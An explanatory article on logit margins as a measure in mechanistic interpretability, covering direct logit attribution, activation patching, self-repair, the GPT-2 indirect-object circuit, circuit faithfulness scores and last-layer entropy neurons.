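# Logit margins as a measure of language model behaviour, and how changes to late layers move them

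## What a logit margin is and how a layer can change it

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a score, called a logit, to every piece of text that could come next. A logit margin, also called a logit difference, is one logit minus another. After "1 + 1 =", for example, it could be the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". After a dangerous request, it could be the logit of a word that opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that opens a compliant reply. The margin is a common measure in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does by what happens inside it. In the usual experiment, researchers change something inside the model, often in its later layers, and record how far the margin moves.

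### From text to scores

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which then goes through a stack of layers. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

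Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales it, a step called final normalisation, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding. The matrix holds one vector u_i for every token i in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). With h for the last residual state, the logit of token i is a dot product:

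z_i = u_i · norm(h)

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

### The margin as odds

For two tokens A and B, the margin is m = z_A − z_B. B is the comparator, the token against which the experimenter measures A. Dividing p_A by p_B cancels the sum in the softmax, which leaves

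p_A / p_B = exp(m), or m = ln(p_A / p_B)

The margin m is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A margin of 0 means even odds, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a margin of 1.25 means odds of about 3.5 to 1. If A and B were the only options, A would then have a probability of 78% and B 22%. A's share is called the pair-normalised probability and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). These figures assume a temperature of 1. The temperature T is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax, so the log-odds become m/T. At T = 0.5, a margin of 1.25 gives the same odds as a margin of 2.5 at temperature 1.

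The pair-normalised figure leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The margin is 1.25 whether A and B hold 78% and 22% of the full-vocabulary probability or 0.078% and 0.022%.

### Why researchers use the gap

A single logit means little by itself. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out, logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting one logit from another removes this arbitrary amount, along with anything else the two tokens' scores share. For example, if a layer raises the scores of all first names equally, the margin between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change. The margin therefore suits experiments on how the model chooses between names, rather than why it expects a name at all.

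Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics and trust the margin most when the results disagree. One reason is that the margin is continuous. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, while the margin also reflects partial shifts toward an answer. Another is that a transformer's components contribute to the logits by addition. A component that adds 2 to a logit has the same effect on it wherever it started, but the probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Experiments on GPT-2 have measured how much the choice of metric matters.

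The margin can also change substantially when probabilities barely change. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability gains less than one percentage point and its logarithm only about 0.01, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. For a fall from 1% to 0.0001%, the logit has to drop by the same amount. They measure the log-odds of one token against all the others in the vocabulary, and prove that raising that token's logit by c, with the others fixed, raises the log-odds by exactly c. The token's margin over any single other token also rises by c.

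But the cancellation that makes the margin useful also hides things. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and an intervention that raises A a little and C a lot:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 66.5% | 2.5 | 17.5% |
| B | 1.0 | 24.5% | 1.0 | 3.9% |
| C | 0.0 | 9.0% | 4.0 | 78.6% |

The margin between A and B rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and A's pair-normalised probability rises from 73% to 82%. But both tokens have become much less likely, and a model that always writes its top token now writes C. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a related problem in the many experiments that start from a run in which the wrong answer has a high probability. Any damage that flattens the distribution makes the wrong answer less likely and so raises the margin, even if the intervention did nothing specifically for the right answer. They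 advise also looking at each answer's own logit or log probability.

### Answers with several spellings

"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so a margin between one spelling of yes and one spelling of no can miss much of the probability on either side. *TAD* (2026), a method for reducing false answers in models that process audio, pools the variants with a formula called log-sum-exp. For a set S of tokens,

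pool(S) = log Σ_{i in S} exp(z_i)

To avoid overflow, the program subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials and adds it back afterwards, which doesn't change the result. Since exp(z_i) is proportional to p_i, the difference between two pools is the log of the ratio of their summed probabilities. The pooled margin can therefore still be read as odds.

Pooling the spellings of each answer can change which answer wins. Suppose two spellings of "yes" have logits 3.0 and 2.8, and two spellings of "no" have 3.3 and 0.5. Comparing the best spelling on each side gives 3.0 − 3.3 = −0.3, so "no" wins. The pools are 3.60 for "yes" and 3.36 for "no", a margin of +0.24, so "yes" wins. The margin also depends on which spellings are listed. Adding one spelling with the same logit as the first raises a pool by 0.69, and adding three raises it by 1.39. A researcher who lists four spellings of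 "yes" and one of "no" can therefore shift the margin by more than a unit without changing the model.

Some answers, such as long numbers, take more than one token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, adds up the log probability of each token in an answer, given the tokens before it, and subtracts one answer's total from another's. For one-token answers, this difference equals the ordinary logit margin because the sum in the softmax cancels again.

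### How a layer moves the margin

Putting the definitions together, the margin is a single dot product:

m = (u_A − u_B) · norm(h)

*For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models represent causation and contrast, calls u_A − u_B the logit difference direction. The further a state lies along this direction, the larger the logit margin of A over B.

The normalisation divides h by a scale s, roughly the typical size of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. (One variant also subtracts the mean and adds a constant, which does not affect the argument.) Folding the learned weights into the direction gives a fixed vector d, with m = (d · h) / s. And h is a sum: the initial token vector e plus the outputs w_1, w_2 and so on of all the layers. So

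m = (d · e + d · w_1 + d · w_2 + … + d · w_L) / s

Each layer contributes its own term to the margin. If a late layer's output has a dot product of 6 with d and the scale is 4, its term is 6/4 = 1.5, and deleting that term lowers the margin by 1.5. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

The contributions are only approximately additive because s depends on the whole of h, so removing one term changes the scale of all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from holding s fixed for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the separate units that make up attention, on 1,000 sequences of text. They estimated each head's effect on the correct token's logit with s fixed, then compared it with the actual change when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed s. The average gap was 49%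 of the average true effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without the normalisation, the gap was exactly zero.

That figure is for single logits and probably differs for margins. A change of scale multiplies the whole margin by one factor, so the error it causes depends on the size of the margin, not the sizes of the two logits. A change of scale also cannot turn a positive margin negative. But some neurons act mainly by changing this scale, and an additive account misses that effect.

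The changes described so far are direct effects. A component's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component, and its indirect effect is the rest. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates the two by replacing a component's output with its output from another run. Making the replacement just before the final normalisation, after all the later layers have run, gives the direct effect. Making it in place, so that the later layers process it, gives the total effect. The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect.

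The MLP in the last layer has only a direct effect on the logits. An early layer's output also stays in the stream to the end, but dozens of later layers take it as input, and most of its influence tends to go through them. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports that vectors added at early layers to make a model perform a task raised the logits of the right labels only after later layers had rotated them towards the labels' unembedding vectors. The later the layer at which a vector was added, the less it was rotated.

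Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on ten school mathematics problems and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one from about layer 40 on changed them little, though it affected the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if late layers mostly contribute to the output independently of one another.

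The direct term does not reliably show how important a component is. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) patched all 1,600 attention heads of a model one by one at ten decisions about a single text. The heads' projections onto the margin direction had essentially no correlation with their measured effects (between −0.11 and +0.07). *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) says that multiplying a component's output by the unembedding gives an "illusory" interpretation if the component works through other components.

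Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that take over when another one fails. If a component adds X to a logit and its backups restore 0.7X when it is removed, the direct effect is X but the measured loss is only 0.3X.

### Patching, steering, ablation and the logit lens

**Activation patching** replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a donor run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and a recipient run on "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A third run repeats the recipient prompt with one state copied from the donor. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to cause the shift. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* expresses the result as a fraction, (patched margin − recipient margin) / (donor margin − recipient margin), where 0 means no change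 and 1 means the donor's full margin. Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from broken to working tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different answers. If an output needs two components at once, breaking either one destroys the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

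**Steering** adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength, to a state. At the last layer, as long as the scale s stays constant, the margin grows in proportion to the strength and the odds grow exponentially, so a push that triples the odds multiplies them by 3^5 = 243 at five times the strength. At high enough strengths, v dominates the state, s grows with the strength, and the margin levels off at a value that depends only on v. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all the layers after it, so no simple formula gives its effect on the margin.

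**Ablation** removes part of a model's computation. Experimenters set a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts, or they remove one direction w, of length 1, from a state h by computing h − (h · w)w. Removing one direction can leave the same information elsewhere in the state. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained simple classifiers to read a quantity from a model's states, deleted the direction each classifier used, and trained new ones on what remained. In every case tested, the new classifier recovered the original accuracy, for example 98.8% against 98.7% before. The models were small and the tasks artificial (counting brackets, tracking odd and even), but the reasoning applies generally. A margin that survives the deletion of one direction may depend on the same information stored elsewhere.

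**The logit lens** reads a model's intermediate states without changing them. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the state after an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In the post's plots, GPT-2's guesses went from nonsense or rough approximations to something close to the final answer, often well before the last layer. In other cases the answer appeared only at the end, as when the model had to repeat the rare word "plasma". The lens assumes that all layers store information along the directions the output uses. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output and often fails in earlier layers. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the state by an estimate of its average effect on the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through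 Lenses* (2026) notes that the two lenses agree at the last layer. With either lens, later layers may not use the token it finds in a state.

### Why a swap after the last layer locates nothing

In the formula z_i = u_i · norm(h), only h, the state at the final position after the last layer, varies from run to run. Replacing all of h with the donor's state therefore gives the donor's logits, margin, probabilities and top token. This happens regardless of what the layers computed or where in the model the relevant computation took place, so a score of 100% shows only that the code runs correctly.

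Jiang ran this check on Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that uses a different mechanism in place of attention but has the same residual stream and output step. Swapping the state after the last layer recovered exactly 100% of the difference in the correct answer's logit, which Jiang calls trivial. Swapping it one layer earlier recovered 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on the other. That result was not guaranteed, because the last layer could still use the recipient's states at all other positions. Even so, a high score at 96% of depth mainly shows that the answer had already reached the final position, and any of the 23 layers before that point could have produced it.

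Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they traced 1,000 facts through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. They used noise to obscure the subject of each sentence, then restored single states. Restoring states at the last token in late layers had strong effects, which they called "unsurprising". The discovery they reported was a second site at the last token of the subject's name, strongest at layer 15 (31% of depth), where the arithmetic of the output step does not require an effect.

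A swap after the last layer also directly affects the choice of only one token, because no later position takes that state as input. It can affect the rest of the reply only through the token chosen. Changes to layers in the second half of the stack seem to have similarly limited effects. When Csordás and colleagues skipped second-half layers at earlier positions only, predictions at later positions hardly changed, except for some special layers near the very top.

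## Choosing between two names in GPT-2

Swapping the whole state after the last layer doesn't show where in the model a choice comes from, so to find out, researchers have to change smaller and earlier parts. They developed much of this method on a task where the model chooses between two names.

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, performs it. Both names are single tokens, so an ordinary logit margin can compare them. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the correct name's logit was higher than the repeated name's in 99.3% of cases, and the average margin was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1.

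The right name had an average probability of only 49%. Given the odds between the two names, very little of the remainder can have gone to the repeated name, so most of it went to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The two sets of sentences differ, but accuracy is most likely lower than 99.3% because the model's first choice is sometimes neither name.

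The margin still became the usual measure for this kind of work. Experimenters now typically run the model on an original sentence and an altered one in which the other name is correct, then take the difference between the two margins. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this difference the "canonical" statistic.

### From the repeated name to the answer

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together do a task. Wang and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from the logits with a technique called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change travel only along chosen routes, such as straight to the logits without passing through other heads. A large fall in the margin meant the route mattered.

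The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at 0. In the order in which the model runs, the main steps are:

1. **Detecting the repeat.** At the second "John", two heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two others, called induction heads, get the same information indirectly. Earlier heads have copied "John" to the token after the first "John", and the induction heads pick it up there.
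2. **Passing it to the end.** At the last token, "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (58% and 67% of depth) put about half of their attention on the second "John" and bring over what the earlier heads left there. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, S being the subject.
3. **Writing the answer.** Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (75% and 83% of depth), the name movers, copy whichever name they attend to. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", and on average 59% of their attention lands on "Mary".
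4. **Pushing against it.** Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (83% and 92% of depth), the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

It is unclear why a model would learn heads that work against its own answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which limits the training penalty for confident mistakes.

The evidence for the copying step is fairly direct. When the experimenters simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what information the early heads pass on by altering those heads' outputs. Giving the outputs a false position for the first "John" lowered the margin at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of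 that effect. So the model relies mostly on the repeated name's position, and much less on which name it was.

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The average margin fell to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the margin was 3.64 and the wrong name had the higher logit in 0.4% of cases.

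When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to write the answer. The eight strongest of these are called backup name movers. Four closely resemble the original name movers, and the other four behave in more mixed ways.

Wang and colleagues also used the margin to evaluate the whole circuit. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. Leaving out heads that lower the margin makes up for leaving out heads that raise it. This makes it difficult to judge a circuit, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the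 margins. For some sets of heads, which they found by deliberate search, the margins differed by up to 3.09. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the margin in normal runs but doesn't contain everything the model can use.

### Margin or probability

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice of metric changes the conclusions. In one experiment, they revisited Meng and colleagues' claim that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts at the last token of the subject's name. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and altered the subject either by swapping in another subject ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") or by adding random noise to its token vectors. Then they restored the original MLP outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, at every token position. They measured the recovery both by the probability of the right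 answer and by its margin over the answer to the other prompt.

The comparison between metrics uses the sum of the effects over all layers at the subject's last token, divided by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more than the middle tokens.

| Alteration | Ratio by probability | Ratio by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
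| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token stands out clearly when effects are measured by probability, but barely when they are measured by margin, where the middle tokens show larger effects if the prompt is altered with noise. This is probably partly because probability grows exponentially with the logits, which makes a large effect look even larger next to a moderate one. Noise also produced a clear peak around layer 16 (33% of depth), two to five times as high as with swapped subjects, regardless of metric.

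Probability can also miss components that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and leaves "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03. They then restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence. Restoring a negative name mover lowers the probability of "Mary", but by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads, which meant −0.027 or lower on the negative side. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so they would have missed it using probability alone. Using the margin, which has no floor, they detected both negative heads. In a version with three unrelated names, "Mary" started at a probability of 0.0005, and they missed both heads when they used probability.

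In the same experiment, though, the margin found only one of the circuit's three name movers, as did probability. The choice of tokens to alter can matter more than the choice of metric, since almost every combination of methods found all three name movers once Zhang and Nanda altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John".

The margin has its own weakness, since it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely, even if the right answer doesn't become more likely. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 3% in the altered run and "John" 60%, a margin of −3.0. A patch that merely damages the model might lower "Mary" to 2% and "John" to 10%, which raises the margin to −1.6. If the margin on the original sentence was +3.0, the patch would count as recovering 23% of the difference, although "Mary" has become less likely.

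The other metrics have different faults. Log probability hardly changes once the model is nearly certain of the right answer, and it can't separate a component that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. A ranking changes only when one token overtakes another. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 (63% of depth), while its probability jumps around layer 17 (71%), where the margin rises only modestly. They suggest a table with one row for each patching experiment and one column for each metric.

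Another useful column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original. It detects any change, including a spurious gain from leaving out negative heads, but also many changes unrelated to the task.

### When later layers make up the loss

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed component, making it seem less important than it was.

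McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit, so their figures concern a single token rather than a margin. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement. In one example, layer 20 (63% of depth) did so when they replaced the output of layer 18 (56%). Late MLPs that normally push the top token's logit down also pushed it down less.

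At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 (72% of depth), a straight-line fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so there must be some other cause.

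Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount differed greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the removal. This variation rules out a simple correction such as dividing every measured effect by 0.3.

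Some of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of a late head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt. Another part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining output.

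Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain the rest by suggesting that many heads may be able to perform the same task, and that the first to perform it also signals that it is done. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. The explanation can't cover everything, because heads for more basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

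According to Rushing and Nanda, this damages the search for circuits less than one might expect, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Borderline components are the ones at risk of being misclassified.

Later layers can also undo part of what earlier layers write when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposite to the one the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers. In the families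 that do show it, a layer's direct effect may overstate how much of its contribution reaches the output.

### Moving the margin through an unused pathway

Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. Patching can have the opposite effect when it replaces just one direction in a component's state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. From an input x, the network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 times the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

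If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from the first value, but the patch spreads it over the first two. This makes the output 2 · 2 + 1 = 5 by switching on a connection that the network never uses, so the result wrongly suggests that the network stores its input along this direction.

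Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in the MLP of layer 8 (67% of depth). This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Using pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, they trained a direction so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. They report two measures. The fractional logit difference decrease is

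1 − (margin after the patch / margin before)

At 0% the logit margin is unchanged, at 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| What they patched | Decrease in margin | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
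| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state cannot affect its output. The trained direction relied on these dimensions, and removing its component in them eliminated most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP, which contains the direction, even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, they could still find a direction that moved the margin, and by more than before.

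Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that the MLP really carries two signals about the order of the names that happen to cancel. If it did, the same would probably have to be true of every MLP between two components that pass information to each other.

The two measures also differ on how large the MLP direction's effect was. Patching it removed nearly half of the margin, but the model named the wrong person in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer the margin because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components of this strength together would reverse the choice. That is a good reason to use the margin when looking for parts of a mechanism, but the 4.2% figure is the relevant one for predicting what the model will write after this one patch.

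### Margin recovery as a test of a circuit

More recent studies score a circuit by how much of the margin it recovers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the formula

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (full margin − margin with everything ablated)

so that 1 means the circuit alone produces the model's full margin.

Different circuits can score highly on the same task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. The paper measured accuracy rather than logit margin, and keeping all outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage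 points.

Averages can also hide differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each sentence of the names task. The circuits fell into two distinct groups, depending on which name came first.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the score most directly. It compares pairs of circuits of equal size and checks whether the one with the better score also gives the full model's answers more often on new prompts. (One of its four tasks counts correct answers instead.) Among circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models, scoring by margin picked the worse circuit in 16.4% of pairs. The figure was 17.6% for a difference in probabilities and 18.0% for KL divergence, so switching to either metric would not have helped. Most of these mistakes were small.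 With KL divergence, picking the worse circuit lowered agreement with the full model by an average of 0.9 to 2 percentage points, depending on the method that had produced the circuits.

Geng and colleagues trace many of the errors to the test conditions. To isolate a circuit, the experimenter replaces the activity outside it with activity from other prompts, so the circuit receives inputs it would never normally receive. For 100 of the wrong rankings by KL divergence, they restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections. This reversed 96 of the rankings, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

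## Last-layer neurons that stretch or shrink every margin

A name mover raises the margin by writing towards one name. A component can also change a margin without favouring either token, by changing the scale s that the final normalisation divides by. Some neurons in the last MLP act mostly in this way, and researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons. A neuron is one of an MLP's hidden values. It writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current value, called its activation.

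### Why a longer state means smaller margins

The margin is m = (d · h) / s. Split the last residual state h into two perpendicular parts, a and b, where b lies in directions that the unembedding ignores. Then d · b = 0 for every pair of tokens, and

m = (d · a) / s, with s² = s_a² + s_b²

where s_a and s_b are the scales that a and b would have alone. The part b adds nothing to the numerator but makes the denominator larger. As long as a stays fixed, every margin is inversely proportional to s.

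Suppose a has a scale of 1 and the top token leads the next by 4 logits. Adding a vector b that is 1.73 times as long as a gives s² = 1 + 3 = 4. The scale doubles, the margin falls to 2, and the odds fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the result could look like this:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
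| A | 6.0 | 98.0% | 3.0 | 84.4% |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8% | 1.0 | 11.4% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2% | 0.0 | 4.2% |

All three margins halve and none changes sign, so the order stays the same. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would have the same effect. However, GPT-2's normalisation also adds a learned constant after dividing, which contributes a fixed amount to each pair's margin, so tokens that are almost tied can still swap places. Dividing by the state's length also contributes to self-repair, since removing a head often shortens the state and so enlarges the effect of the remaining components.

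The change doesn't affect what a model writes if it always picks its top token, but it may if the model samples from its probabilities. With a large vocabulary, those probabilities can change drastically. If one token leads 50,000 others by 12 logits each, it has a probability of 76%. Halving the margins lowers that to 0.8%, although the token still ranks first.

### How researchers found the neurons

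Most language models train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in a retrained GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). Most were uninteresting, but neuron 945 in layer 23 (the last layer), which had the 15th largest weights, barely affected the logits directly. By their measure, its effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's.

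They fixed this neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the scale and spread the probability over more tokens, but mostly left the rank of the true next token unchanged. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, which is why these are called entropy neurons. Predictions improved where the model had been overconfident and worsened where it had been underconfident.

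Neuron 2882, one layer earlier (92% of depth), writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers both the scale and the entropy. A vector can shorten the state only by cancelling part of it, so the state must already contain a component along this direction. This may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found that raising the first neuron's activation lowered the entropy. They caution that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses that neuron to regulate uncertainty.

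Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what the neurons do on ordinary text. To find them in GPT-2 Small, they computed the cosine similarity between each last-layer neuron's output vector and every token's unembedding vector, then took the variance over the vocabulary. A neuron with low variance moves all logits by similar amounts, and the softmax cancels this shared shift. They selected six neurons with low variance and large weights, all in layer 11 (92% of depth).

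These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues sorted the directions in GPT-2 Small by how strongly they affect the logits, and found that the last dozen or so had almost no effect. They call this group an effective null space. Its existence is surprising because the unembedding turns only 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so one might expect training to use every dimension.

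To measure how much of a neuron's influence passes through the normalisation, they replaced its activation with its average and recorded how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next.) They did this once with the scale free to change and once with the scale frozen at its original value:

total effect = average absolute change in loss, with s recomputed

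direct effect = average absolute change in loss, with s frozen

share through the normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

If the loss changes by 0.010 when the scale is free to change and by 0.002 when it is frozen, the change in scale accounts for 80% of the effect. "Direct effect" here means only the effect with the scale frozen, while the usual definition also includes the change in scale.

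For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other model families, but the share was about 80% in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 and only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. So in some models, much of the effect of a neuron that fits the description may still come from changing the logits directly.

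### When the model uses them

Neuron 2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model read "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron was active and reduced the loss. This hedging affects token probabilities, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* distinguishes from how a model computes the confidence it states in words.

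*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for the confidence a model states. In the first, stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities, so changing the scale of the margins should change it too. In the second, it depends partly on separate signals.

The neuron's effect is clearest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues made 100 sequences of 200 tokens, each a 100-token passage of web text repeated once. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the second copy because it can continue the text from the first. When they stopped neuron 2378 from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

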